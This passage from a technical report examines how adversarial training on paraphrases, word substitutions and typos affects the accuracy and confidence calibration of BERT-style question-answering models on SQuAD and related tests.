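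Xu and colleagues tested ESC on Gan and Ng's two sets of paraphrased questions, the 1,062 generated by software and the 56 written by hand. These are the F1 scores for BERT-base:

| Questions | BERT | BERT with ESC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased by software | 85.3 | 86.3 | +1.0 |
| Originals of those questions | 88.0 | 88.9 | +0.9 |
| Paraphrased by hand | 56.6 | 60.8 | +4.2 |
| Originals of those questions | 88.9 | 88.5 | −0.4 |

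The gain of 1.0 point is weak evidence of robustness, because the score on the original questions rose almost as much, so the gap between original and paraphrased questions narrowed only from 2.7 to 2.6 points. The gain of 4.2 points is larger, but exact match on the same test rose only from 51.8% to 53.6%, a difference of one question out of 56. For BERT-large, F1 rose by 0.5 and 1.3 points, and exact match on the handwritten questions didn't change.

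ESC improved BERT-base more on AddSent, raising F1 from 52.9 to 57.0. Averaging the neighbours alone added only 0.1 points and the second loss term alone added 1.5, so most of the gain came from combining them.

#### What a perturbed vector can represent

An average of neighbouring embeddings doesn't correspond to any word a person could type. At best, it represents "a word of roughly this kind". That may be useful for *connection*, whose neighbours might include *link*. But false synonyms are still a problem when working with vectors. A model that learns to treat the average of *first*, *third* and *fourth* as equivalent to *second* learns to ignore the difference between them.

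Lee and colleagues perturbed word embeddings to increase the model's loss, then looked up which word each new vector matched best. For about 20% of the perturbed words, the best match was no longer the original word. Adding the perturbed examples to the training data raised BERT-base's F1 on clean SQuAD by only 0.1 points.

Lee and colleagues' own method trains a small network to choose how much random noise to add to each word's embedding. Training rewards noise that leaves the correct answer likely and penalises noise that differs too much from a preset distribution. The perturbed vectors rarely matched a different word. F1 on clean SQuAD rose from 88.6 to 89.4. Adding random noise from the preset distribution, without any learning, raised it to 89.0, so about half of the gain didn't depend on the network. The score on biomedical questions rose from 59.8 to 61.7. These are useful gains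 in general accuracy, but Lee and colleagues did not test the model on substituted words.

Perturbing vectors in these ways also keeps the number and order of tokens fixed, so it can't simulate a typo that splits a word into several tokens, or a paraphrase that shortens or reorders a sentence. It is best suited to single-word changes.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Few recent studies both train and test extractive question answering models on synonyms. The closest is by Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, who in 2025 retrained DeBERTa-large, a newer encoder, on each of 13 artificial perturbations in turn. One perturbation replaced words with PPDB synonyms and another with words that a language model chose from the context, both at a rate of 30%. The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether such training helps with real Wikipedia edits, rather than with synonyms.

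Other recent work focuses on misleading sentences. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) tested ELECTRA models on AddSent and found that their main weaknesses were swapped names and negation. The best mixture for adversarial training was 80% clean and 20% adversarial examples. With further training to tell names apart, exact match reached 89.9% on AddSent and 90.7% on clean SQuAD. Like the defences of Welbl and colleagues, this method teaches a model which word changes matter. It doesn't address harmless synonyms, and the evidence on those is still mostly from 2022 or earlier.

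## Paraphrased passages and paraphrased questions

Paraphrasing a passage can leave BERT's score almost unchanged or cut it in half, depending on which sentences change and how researchers pick the test questions. Paraphrasing the question has a similarly wide range of effects. A claim that training made BERT robust to paraphrases therefore means little without a description of the test.

### Rewording the sentences around the answer

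When Wu, Arendt and Volkova paraphrased every sentence except the one containing the answer, clean-trained BERT made only 34 more errors, or 0.3% of the questions. Most SQuAD questions depend on a single sentence, so changing the others has little effect. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) cite an earlier finding that shuffling a passage's sentences lowered BERT-large's score on SQuAD by only about 1.2%. If BERT makes so little use of how the sentences connect, rewording the surrounding ones shouldn't matter much either.

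Adversarial training therefore had almost nothing to correct, and it introduced new errors. Those errors are a reason not to train on such paraphrases, but they do not show whether BERT can learn to recognise a reworded answer sentence.

### Avoiding the words BERT relies on

Wu, Arendt and Volkova also tried a harsher attack, which forces the paraphraser to avoid the words that matter most to the model:

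1. They removed one word from the passage, ran the model again and noted its answer and confidence, then did the same for every other word.
2. They ranked a word as important if removing it made the model less confident in a correct answer or more confident in a wrong one.
3. They had the paraphraser rewrite the text without the five most important words.

Attacking a 120-word passage takes about 120 extra runs of the model, but the attacker doesn't need to see the model's parameters. On 1,000 questions from the development set, F1 fell from 89.96 to 84.55. Many of the important words also appeared in the question, which suggests that BERT finds answers partly by matching words in the question to words in the passage.

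The published example shows that the attack can remove the information needed to answer the question. The question is "Who led the Broncos with 105 receptions?" In the original passage, Demaryius Thomas is a "veteran receiver" with 105 receptions for 1,304 yards. In the paraphrase, he is a "veteran earman" who "was leading a team of 1,304 yards and six touchdowns". BERT changed its answer to Emmanuel Sanders, another player in the same sentence. That answer is wrong, but the paraphrase no longer mentions the 105 receptions. A number has no synonym, so a paraphraser that is not allowed to repeat it will tend to drop the fact.

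Si and colleagues had similar trouble with a different paraphraser. They checked 50 paraphrased exam passages and found that 15 no longer supported an answer, 13 of them because key information was missing, so they left paraphrases out of their benchmark.

In the example, the paraphraser also rewrote the answer sentence, which the untargeted test had left alone. Some of the 5.4-point drop may come from that change rather than from the banned words. Paraphrasing the answer sentence without banning any words would separate the two effects. Wu, Arendt and Volkova did not report retraining BERT against this attack, so nobody knows how much of the loss training could recover, though it could not recover the loss on questions whose clue the paraphraser deleted.

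### Rewording the whole passage

In *Are Machine Reading Comprehension Systems Robust to Context Paraphrasing?*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2023) reworded whole passages, including the answer sentences, by back-translating the SQuAD development set through each of 12 languages. They kept the questions whose answers still appeared word for word, then tested RoBERTa-large, a close relative of BERT.

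RoBERTa's F1 fell by only 1.5 to 2.2 points when the pivot language was Spanish, French, German, Italian, Dutch or Swedish. It fell by 19 points with Hindi, probably in large part because the translations were worse. The researchers examined 247 questions that RoBERTa had answered correctly on the original passage but not on the paraphrase, and found only 53 (21%) where people could still find the answer and RoBERTa's answer was clearly wrong. Most of the apparent failures were therefore not failures of robustness, and even a two-point loss may be an overestimate.

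The researchers wanted only genuine failures in their final test set, so they used GPT-3.5 to select them and kept the five pivot languages on which it had done best. This left 158 questions. In the hand-checked sample, 69% of GPT-3.5's choices for those languages were right, so about 49 of the 158 questions are probably unsuitable. The true number may be higher, because the researchers chose the languages and measured the 69% on the same small sample.

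They then added 8,075 questions with passages back-translated through Finnish to the SQuAD training set and retrained five models, all of them BERT or its descendants. These are the F1 scores before and after retraining:

| Model | Original passages | Paraphrased passages |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 81.70 → 85.77 | 40.69 → 43.58 |
| SpanBERT-large | 84.72 → 88.96 | 42.62 → 48.29 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 92.64 → 93.52 | 54.16 → 55.78 |
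| DeBERTa-large | 93.58 → 94.81 | 49.74 → 51.77 |
| DistilBERT-base | 73.50 → 73.58 | 39.05 → 36.18 |

Clean-trained BERT's score halved, but the test contains only questions on which a similar model had already failed. The test is therefore useful for comparing models or training methods, but not for predicting how often paraphrasing a passage will cause an error.

Retraining did little for BERT on paraphrased passages. Its exact-match answers rose from 52 to 54 of 158 on those passages and from 119 to 129 on the originals. Before retraining, BERT made 67 more errors on the paraphrased passages than on the originals, so the recovered share is 2/67, or 3% (calculated for this report, like the other counts and shares in this section). The larger gain on the originals suggests that BERT became slightly better in general, or that the second training run was luckier, rather than that it learned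 to handle paraphrases. SpanBERT gained nine correct answers on each version, which also suggests that the improvement was not specific to paraphrases.

The low recovered share is partly due to the test set. If about 49 questions have no clear answer or a disputable one, a large part of the 67 excess errors may be impossible to fix with any training. When the researchers read 50 of the models' failures, they found some where the paraphrase had changed the meaning or the model's answer was arguably correct. In others, the paraphraser had replaced a keyword or rearranged the answer sentence. For example, one original sentence mentions "British engineer Arthur Woolf" near the end, and the paraphrase moves him to the front. Asked for Woolf's nationality, a model changed its answer from *British* to *engineer*.

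### Mild paraphrases of the question

The evidence for training on paraphrased questions is somewhat better. Gan and Ng tested BERT on 1,062 lightly reworded SQuAD questions that people had checked. They did not select the questions to be hard for BERT, so the results are a fairer estimate of the effect of ordinary rewording. F1 fell from 90.78 on the original questions to 87.63 on the reworded ones.

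Even a tiny change to a question can mislead a model. In one of Gan and Ng's examples, a model correctly answered "What was happening to subscriber numbers in other areas of Europe?" with *flattened*. When "happening to" was replaced with "going on with", it answered *growth*. Neither phrase appears in the part of the passage that holds the answer, so the number of words the question shares with that part doesn't explain the error.

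Gan and Ng then added 25,000 automatically paraphrased training questions and retrained the model on the enlarged set. F1 on the paraphrased test rose to 88.62. Using F1 losses in place of error counts, the recovered share is

(88.62 − 87.63) / (90.78 − 87.63) = 0.99 / 3.15 = 31%

BERT's answers exactly matched the reference for 888 of the 1,062 original questions and 848 of the paraphrased versions. Retraining raised the second figure to 859, recovering 11 of the 40 lost. By McNemar's test, a gain of 11 is significant only if the original and retrained models disagreed on no more than 31 questions, about 3%. Models trained on different data probably disagree more often than that, so the gain could be due to chance. DrQA and BiDAF, two older networks that Gan and Ng retrained in the same way, also improved, which makes a small real benefit more likely.

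### Questions worded towards a wrong answer

Gan and Ng designed their second test to exploit word matching. Earlier researchers had noticed that models trained on SQuAD tend to find a part of the passage that shares many words with the question and return a nearby phrase of the right type, such as a date for a *when* question. This often works, but it fails if the question's words occur near the wrong date.

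One of Gan and Ng's passages states that 826 instalments of *Doctor Who* "have been televised since 1963", and later that the series was filmed for HDTV starting with a 2009 special. A model correctly answered *2009* to "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?" When Gan and Ng reworded the question as "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?", the model answered *1963*. The new question still asks about HDTV, but it shares the words *since*, *been* and *televised* with the sentence about 1963.

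They wrote 56 such questions by hand. BERT's F1 fell from 89.31 on the original questions to 63.18 on these. They then generated 25,000 training questions using words from parts of the passage that contained another item of the answer's type. Retraining with these questions raised F1 to 73.85, recovering 10.67 of the 26.13 points lost, or 41%.

| Model and test | Original questions | Paraphrased | Paraphrased, after retraining | Recovered share |
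|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, mild | 90.78 | 87.63 | 88.62 | 31% |
| DrQA, mild | 76.25 | 74.25 | 75.00 | 38% |
| BiDAF, mild | 76.85 | 73.51 | 75.94 | 73% |
| BERT, misleading | 89.31 | 63.18 | 73.85 | 41% |
| DrQA, misleading | 81.02 | 48.94 | 49.86 | 3% |
| BiDAF, misleading | 81.55 | 38.30 | 47.49 | 21% |

The increase of 10.67 points is based on very few questions. BERT answered 46 of the 56 original questions exactly. It answered 32 of the paraphrases exactly before retraining and 39 after, a gain of seven. The 95% margin of error on the share answered exactly after retraining is about 12 percentage points.

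Whether a net gain of seven questions is statistically significant depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If retraining corrected seven answers and spoiled none, McNemar's exact test gives a 1.6% chance of a split at least that uneven when retraining has no real effect. If it corrected nine and spoiled two, the chance is 6.5%, which misses the usual 5% threshold. Gan and Ng report only totals, so either case is possible.

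Scores on this set also vary widely between models that had no adversarial training. Xu and colleagues' BERT-large, trained only on clean data, reached 79.6 F1 and got 42 of the 56 questions exactly right, more than Gan and Ng's BERT did after retraining. Gan and Ng probably used the large version too, since their clean scores closely match those Devlin and colleagues reported for it. Xu and colleagues' model also scored higher on clean text, with 93.3 F1 on the development set. Choosing a better starting model may therefore help at least as much as training on misleading questions. Xu and colleagues warn, however, that scores on the 56-question set fluctuate because it is so small.

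### The cost on clean text

Both kinds of retraining slightly lowered BERT's F1 on the clean development set, from 91.00 to 90.88 with mild paraphrases and to 90.49 with misleading ones. Measured by exact match, BERT made about 27 and 73 more errors, respectively, on the 10,570 questions. Either difference could come from chance variation between training runs, but DrQA and BiDAF also lost between 0.4 and 1.3 points each time, so the retraining probably does cause a small drop.

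If the gain on misleading questions is also real, it outweighs the loss once such questions make up about 5% of those a system receives. Few users will accidentally word that many of their questions in a way that suggests a wrong answer, so the training makes more sense for a system that people deliberately try to mislead.

### Why BERT learns to match words

Lai and colleagues investigated why models learn to match words when they could learn to recognise paraphrases. They took SQuAD questions that shared more than 75% of their content words with the answer sentence and back-translated that sentence through German and Chinese. They kept the cases where the overlap dropped to 25% or less, then made two versions of each passage. The hard version contains only the reworded answer sentence, so matching words no longer works. The easy version contains both the original and the reworded sentence.

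They built a second dataset by rewording questions that start with *who*, *when* or *where*. For the easy versions, they deleted the sentences containing other people, dates or places, so a model could find the answer by its type alone. In a sample of 80 questions from the two datasets, 76 were still answerable.

BERT-base and BiDAF both did worse on hard questions as the share of easy ones in the training data rose from 0% to 90%. On the second dataset, BiDAF's F1 on hard questions fell from 69% to 55%. The researchers trained each model five times per mixture, so these trends are more reliable than most results in this area.

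BERT also learns easy questions faster. On the second dataset, it reached 90% F1 on its training questions after 250 steps when they were all easy and after 350 when they were all hard. When trained on a mixture, it learns the easy method first. If that method is enough to answer most of the training questions, the rest add little to the average loss, so they do little to make BERT learn a harder method.

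BERT's reliance on word matching is a plausible explanation for Gan and Ng's results. A mild paraphrase such as *related to* for *associated with* leaves most of the question's words in place, so a model can usually still answer by matching words. Adding 25,000 such questions to the training data mostly reinforces this approach. The misleading questions penalise it, because the matching words are near a wrong answer.

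Gan and Ng don't report how BERT did on the misleading test after training on mild paraphrases, which would be the most direct check of this explanation. BERT had also lost 26 points on the misleading test and only three on the mild one, so a bigger gain on the misleading test doesn't by itself prove that the training data were better.

The 25,000 added questions made up 22% of the enlarged training set. Lai and colleagues' results suggest that a larger share would further reduce the model's reliance on word matching, although performance on clean text might also drop further. The equivalent for passages would be to paraphrase the answer sentence and keep only cases where few of the question's words remain. Models trained mostly on Lai and colleagues' hard questions did well on both versions, so BERT can learn from such data. However, the same translation software produced the training and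 test paraphrases, so the skill may not extend to paraphrases written by people.

### Similar gains without paraphrases

Retraining on 25,000 extra questions gives the model more data as well as different wording. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2020), in *Improving the Robustness of QA Models to Challenge Sets*, tested BERT-base on the same two sets after training it on generated questions that were not paraphrases. Their software picked possible answers from SQuAD's training passages and generated 432,000 new questions about them. They trained BERT on these questions first and then on the original ones.

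| BERT-base, F1 | Mild paraphrases | Misleading paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training | 85.7 | 50.2 |
| With the new generated questions | 86.7 | 59.0 |
| Average of three clean-trained models | 86.4 | 53.2 |

The gains of 1.0 and 8.8 points are close to the 0.99 and 10.67 points that Gan and Ng gained with paraphrases made for each test. They came even though human raters found nearly a quarter of the generated questions hard to understand and about 30% of the answers incorrect. Shinoda and colleagues attribute the gains to the variety of their questions, since other generators mostly produce *what* questions. Three other sets of generated questions, each larger than theirs, changed the score on mild paraphrases by at most half a point.

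Gan and Ng's gains may therefore come partly from more varied training questions in general. Training a model on 25,000 new questions that are not paraphrases could test this. Averaging the predictions of three clean-trained models is another useful baseline. Without new data, it gave 0.7 of the 1.0-point gain on mild paraphrases, though it takes three times the computing power.

### Later and specialised studies

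*Assessing Reliability of BERT-Based Models on Question Answering Tasks* (Yadav, Harjule and colleagues, 2026) is the newest test of BERT on paraphrased questions, and it involved no retraining. It compared four encoders on paraphrases of questions from SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC, a dataset of conversations. RoBERTa gave the most consistent answers, while ALBERT and DistilBERT were much less consistent.

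Two medical studies support training on varied wording or changing the model to handle paraphrased questions. Moon and Fan (2020), in *How You Ask Matters*, trained BERT on clinical questions that each came in several phrasings. Accuracy ranged from 0.74 to 0.80 depending on which single phrasing they used for training, and pooling all of them worked best. The pooled set presumably had more examples, which may explain part of its advantage. *Entity-Enriched Neural Models for Clinical Question Answering* (2020) reports that adding information about medical terms and training on several tasks at once improved results on paraphrased questions by about 5% over BERT.

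Training on paraphrases can work much better when the original data have little variety. In *RetiJev* (2026), adding one paraphrase of each training case raised the accuracy of a small language model for eye disease from 78.1% to 97.4% on clinical notes reworded by software whose output it had not seen in training. Without the paraphrases, the model had seen the notes in only one standard style. SQuAD's questions already vary much more in wording, so paraphrasing them probably adds less.

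## Confidence after training on perturbed text

A system that makes mistakes can still be useful if its confidence scores show which answers to doubt, because it can then withhold those answers or pass them to a person. Training on perturbed text changes the scores as well as the answers, and a model that makes fewer errors after this training may also have scores that are worse at flagging the remaining errors. The calculations and worked examples in this section were made for this report.

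### How Wu and colleagues measured confidence

Wu, Arendt and Volkova based their confidence score on how spread out a model's start and end probabilities are. The usual measure of spread is entropy:

H(p) = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

Entropy is 0 if one word has all the probability and log n if n words share it equally. Dividing by log n gives the normalised entropy H_n, which runs from 0 to 1, and the score is

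confidence = 1 − (H_n(start) + H_n(end)) / 2

With ELMo, the software output a probability for every word. With BERT, it output probabilities only for the chosen start and end words, so as a shortcut the researchers spread the remaining probability evenly over all the other words.

The shortcut can make a large difference. Suppose a passage has 100 words and the start and end probabilities follow the same pattern:

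| Probability of the top word | Where the rest goes | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Evenly over the other 99 words | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | Evenly over the other 99 words | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | All on one rival word | 0.85 |

In the second row, the entropy is −0.5 ln 0.5 − 0.5 ln(0.5/99), or 2.99, and 1 − 2.99/ln 100 is 0.35. In the third row, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69.

Spreading the remaining probability evenly gives the highest possible entropy, so the shortcut can understate BERT's confidence but never overstate it. When BERT's two main candidates are players' names, most of the remaining probability probably goes to the second name, which is closer to the third row than to the second. This weakens the paper's finding that BERT is less confident than the ELMo model when it is wrong, because only BERT's scores used the shortcut. BERT computes the full distributions, so anyone repeating the study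 can use them instead of the shortcut.

The third row also shows a weakness in the formula. A toss-up between two answers scores 0.85, although the chosen answer has at best an even chance of being right. In a passage of 1,000 words, the same toss-up would score 0.90, so scores from short and long passages are not comparable. The probability of the top answer is easier to interpret. Brom (2026) proves in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that, with three or more options, this probability and the formula's score can also rank two answers differently by how doubtful they are.

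The shortcut matters less when comparing BERT models with each other. It affects all of them, and for passages of the same length, a higher top probability still gives a higher score.

### Confident errors after adversarial training

Look-alike characters made models trained on clean text less certain than word substitutions or paraphrases did. Low confidence could have flagged some of BERT's 4,028 errors on passages with look-alike characters.

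After adversarial training, word substitutions caused the most high-confidence errors. Wu and colleagues conclude that substituting words is the best way to make a model confidently wrong. This is plausible, since nothing marks a substitute as suspicious, but part of the result reflects the larger number of errors that substitutions caused overall. With every training passage perturbed, BERT still made 2,941 errors on substituted words and 1,856 on look-alikes. If the same share of errors were highly confident in both cases, substitutions would produce 58% more high-confidence errors. Comparing the share of errors above a fixed confidence would be better than comparing counts.

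The most worrying result is for look-alikes, where adversarial training otherwise worked well. When none or half of the training passages were perturbed, BERT's wrong answers had confidence scores from 0 to 1. When all were perturbed, or when the training set included both clean and perturbed copies, the wrong answers scored above 0.8. For a 100-word passage with equal start and end probabilities, a score of 0.8 requires a top probability of about 0.88.

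The extra perturbed data probably made BERT more confident in its wrong answers. Training could also have raised the average confidence of the remaining errors by correcting doubtful answers, but the model trained on half-perturbed passages made only 75 more errors than the one trained on fully perturbed passages. Those corrections can't account for the difference unless very few of the half-perturbed model's errors had confidence below 0.8. If BERT had learned to look for the unaltered answer span, that could also make it confident regardless of the question.

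A threshold of 0.8 would be useless for such a model. If all 1,856 errors are above it, the system withholds none of them, and the accuracy of the answers it gives cannot exceed the 82.4% it reaches with no threshold. A threshold of 0.95 might work, but that depends on how confident the model is in its correct answers, and the plot shows only wrong ones.

Some of these confident errors are probably acceptable answers. The same plot shows that BERT was often confident on questions where the human annotators disagreed. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, examined 100 confident errors that a SQuAD-trained BERT system made on TriviaQA. In 62% of them, the answer was a valid alternative or differed only slightly from the reference, compared with 34% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

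### Fewer errors and better calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts N answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its number of answers, n_b:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

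Confidence here has to be the probability that an answer is correct. The entropy score isn't that probability, so a score of 0.83 doesn't mean that 83% of answers with that score are correct, and Wu and colleagues don't report an expected calibration error (ECE).

A model can make fewer errors and still become worse calibrated. The numbers below are invented, for 1,000 questions about perturbed passages:

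| | Clean training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| More confident answers | 500 at 0.90, of which 430 right | 900 at 0.97, of which 756 right |
| Less confident answers | 500 at 0.40, of which 190 right | 100 at 0.60, of which 50 right |
| All errors | 380 | 194 |
| Errors above 0.8 confidence | 70 | 144 |
| ECE | 0.03 | 0.13 |

Adversarial training nearly halves the number of errors in this example, but it doubles the number of confident errors and quadruples the ECE. It may still be the better choice. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, the adversarially trained model gives 326 more right answers and 74 more wrong ones, which is an improvement unless the harm from a wrong answer is more than 4.4 times the benefit of a right one.

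A model can have a low ECE without its confidence being useful. If it is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, its ECE is 0, but its right and wrong answers get the same score. Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, found something close to this in a system that searches Wikipedia and uses BERT to select an answer. They applied temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This makes the model more or less confident overall without changing the answers it chooses.

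On questions like those in its training data, temperature scaling reduced the system's ECE from 27.1% to 4.0%. The researchers also measured MacroCE, which averages two numbers: how far confidence falls short of 1 on right answers, and how far it exceeds 0 on wrong ones. Temperature scaling barely changed MacroCE, which went from 43.6% to 42.5%. In the invented example, MacroCE rises from 0.37 to 0.46, so the adversarially trained model is worse by this measure too.

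### Does perturbed training usually cause overconfidence?

Results from other tasks are mixed. Kim, Na and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, trained RoBERTa to classify text and tested several ways of varying the training examples. On film reviews, replacing words with synonyms lowered the ECE from 4.1% to 3.5%. Combining synonym replacement with random deletions, swaps and insertions lowered it to 3.0%, and accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points. These figures are averages over five runs. All the test text was clean, so the model's confidence scores could still be unreliable on perturbed text.

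Two newer studies of classifiers are less encouraging. When *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared similar image models, it reproduced an earlier finding that adversarial training improves calibration, but it found the opposite across a broad and varied set of models. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports that several adversarial training methods made classifiers more accurate under attack but worse at ranking their answers from most to least reliable. These methods may behave differently from fine-tuning on a fixed set of perturbed passages.

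Overconfidence can also make a model look more robust than it is. Many attacks try one change at a time and keep whichever lowers the model's confidence most. If confidence is always close to 100%, the differences between changes are too small to give the attack much guidance. Raina and colleagues showed this by raising the confidence of an ordinary DeBERTa classifier without changing its predictions. Its accuracy under a word-substitution attack rose from 20% to 59%. An adversarial training method that caused extreme overconfidence reached 61%, while four methods without this side effect reached only 24% to 27%. Most of the apparent gain disappeared once the researchers corrected the confidence scores.

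Random typos, substitutions and paraphrases are generated without using the model's confidence, so this problem doesn't affect the error counts for look-alikes. It could affect the attack that bans a model's most important words from a paraphrase, because that attack uses confidence. Anyone who tests a retrained model with that attack should apply temperature scaling first.

### Predicting errors from the question and answer

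If confidence is unreliable, other features might help identify likely errors. Wu and colleagues found that the clearest sign was answer length, with BERT's longer answers more likely to be wrong on both SQuAD and TriviaQA. Exact-match scoring may explain part of this, since a long answer leaves more room to disagree about which words belong in it. They found no relation between errors and the length of the question or passage. Reading difficulty hardly mattered on SQuAD, where the median school grade level was 13.0 for passages with errors and 12.9 for the others.

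A classifier built from decision trees was then trained to predict whether an answer would be wrong. Its inputs included the training condition, the type of question, the passage's reading level, and the lengths of the question, passage and answer. The F1 scores here measure the share of correct predictions, not word overlap. The baseline always predicts the more common outcome.

| Model and perturbation | Always predicting the more common outcome | Error predictor |
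|---|---|---|
| BERT, look-alikes | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| BERT, words | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| BERT, paraphrases | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| ELMo, look-alikes | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| ELMo, words | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| ELMo, paraphrases | 0.65 | 0.65 |

For BERT, the predictor is almost useless. Even the gain of 0.01 may be an overestimate, because the data contain the same questions under several training conditions, and the researchers shuffled the data before splitting it into training and test sets. The same question could therefore appear in both sets.

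The larger gain for ELMo on look-alikes comes from the training condition. The clean-trained ELMo model was wrong on 75% of those questions, and the other three were wrong on 28% to 36%. Predicting "wrong" for the clean-trained model and "right" for the others would be correct 70% of the time without looking at the question, but this doesn't help someone running a single model.

The predictor's inputs did not include BERT's own confidence, which was probably the most useful information available. Kamath and colleagues built a similar predictor, which they call a calibrator, from the passage length, the answer length and BERT's five highest probabilities. With all these inputs, the system could answer 56% of the questions while keeping 80% of its answers right. Without the probabilities, it could answer only 25% at the same accuracy. Leaving out answer length made almost no difference.

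### Withholding doubtful answers

A system's coverage is the share of questions it answers. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and should raise the accuracy of the remaining answers. In Kamath and colleagues' main experiment, half of the test questions came from SQuAD, on which they had trained BERT, and half from a different dataset. At a confidence of 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on the other questions, so a single threshold was too strict for SQuAD and too lenient for the other dataset.

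The researchers compared two ways of using 2,000 examples from a third dataset. Adding them to BERT's training data raised coverage at 80% accuracy from 48% to 52%, while using them to train the calibrator raised it to 56%. When the examples came from the same dataset as the unfamiliar test questions, retraining BERT worked better. By analogy, adversarial training makes sense when a deployer can reproduce the noise, and a calibrator makes sense when the noise is hard to predict. This analogy needs testing, because none of the test sets contained deliberate perturbations.

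Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, compared BERT-base's top probability with several more elaborate methods on 17 datasets. None was consistently and considerably better, and all were worse on adversarial test sets, which involved comparing pairs of sentences rather than answering questions. These results are compatible with Kamath and colleagues' findings, because Varshney and colleagues trained their calibrators only on familiar data. Kamath and colleagues' calibrator also lost nearly all its advantage when the test questions all came from one source.

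Similarly, *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) found that classifiers of noisy text improved consistently when they withheld the least certain 1% to 15% of their predictions. It also found that simple uncertainty scores based on the top probability or entropy worked well.

Typos do not always make calibration clearly worse. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested models that choose between options supplied with each query. A 20% typo rate lowered the smallest model's accuracy by ten points on a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its ECE rose by 0.03, but the confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 0.09. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that GPT-4's stated confidence had a high ECE even before attacks, which usually raised it further.

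Even a modest loss of accuracy can make a confidence threshold miss its target. Brom studied the same kind of model, which chooses among options, and set thresholds on clean text so that 95% of the accepted decisions would be right. Typos, alone or mixed with other noise, lowered the accuracy of one fine-tuned model by 2.4 to 5.7 points. Yet in 11 of 12 noisy conditions, at least 95% of the thresholds missed the target. The model had been so accurate on clean text that the thresholds accepted almost every decision, which left little margin for extra errors.

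Typos also changed individual decisions made with high confidence. A search for harmful typos changed 27.5% of 200 Portuguese decisions with a single typo each. Among all decisions changed by one or a few typos, the median confidence before the attack was 0.9999.

Adding noise to half of the training examples raised this model's accuracy on noisy Portuguese text from 93.0% to 94.6%, with no loss on clean text. This closed about half of the gap to its clean accuracy of 96.4%, similar to the 51% recovered for BERT on artificial typos in questions. The system would still have to withhold some answers to reach the 95% target.

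### What to measure before setting a threshold

None of these studies measures the calibration of a span-selecting BERT model before and after training on typos, word substitutions or paraphrases. Anyone deploying such a model therefore has to measure its calibration themselves, on the exact model they will deploy. A confidence threshold chosen before adversarial training can't be relied on afterwards, because the same score may correspond to a different probability that the answer is correct.

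The test questions and passages should resemble the system's real traffic, with clean and noisy text in realistic proportions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) fitted its confidence correction on TriviaQA and used it on another dataset without refitting, and notes that no statistical guarantee holds after such a change of dataset. People should check whether confident answers marked as errors are actually wrong.

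For each candidate threshold τ, the deployer needs two numbers:

coverage(τ) = answers with confidence of at least τ / all questions

accuracy(τ) = right answers with confidence of at least τ / all answers with confidence of at least τ

Both are worth calculating separately for clean text and for each kind of perturbation. A threshold can reach 95% accuracy overall because most of the traffic is clean, even if a third of the accepted answers on misspelled text are wrong. Comparing the clean-trained and adversarially trained models at the same coverage shows whether adversarial training improved the ranking of answers or just made the model more confident.

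The calibration sample has to be large enough to support the accuracy claim. Choosing the lowest threshold at which the sample reaches the target accuracy was unreliable in 147 of Brom's 190 evaluations, even though the calibration and test data came from the same source. It is safer to choose a threshold at which the lower confidence bound on accuracy reaches the target. Brom's version of this method needs at least 58 accepted answers, all correct, to support a claim of 95% accuracy, and at least 298 for 99%. With 400 accepted answers, at most about 12 can be wrong for a 95% claim. Each kind of noise that gets its own accuracy claim needs its own sample of this size.

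## Accuracy on clean text and on edits not seen in training

In most of the tests described so far, the same software perturbed the training and test text, so the tests can show that BERT has learned to handle that software's changes. A deployer also needs to know how much the training reduces accuracy on clean text and whether it helps with other kinds of changes. Wu, Arendt and Volkova reported neither. The most useful evidence on both comes from Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro ("Wu and colleagues" below), who retrained encoders and tested them on changes that Wikipedia's editors had made to SQuAD passages. Their paper appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in the *Findings of the ACL* in July 2026. The question counts, recovered shares and break-even points below were calculated for this report.

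### From edit history to test passage

Wu and colleagues collected the full Wikipedia revision history of each article in the development set and compared each revision with the one before. They kept the paragraphs that an editor had modified if both versions had more than 500 characters. Where the earlier version matched a SQuAD passage, they used the later version as the edited test passage.

The questions and reference answers stayed the same, and every reference answer still had to appear in the edited passage. A model could therefore still copy the answer, but the new text might no longer support it. To check, two people answered questions about 210 edited passages on which at least one encoder had switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and a third person settled disagreements. People could still find the answer in 86% of cases. In the same researchers' 2023 study of back-translated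 passages, only 21% of the apparent failures they checked were genuine.

The edits are also more varied than those a typo generator or paraphraser produces. The most common were copy-editing and elaboration, but editors also updated facts, moved material, simplified the text and occasionally vandalised it.

### Why the average drops were small

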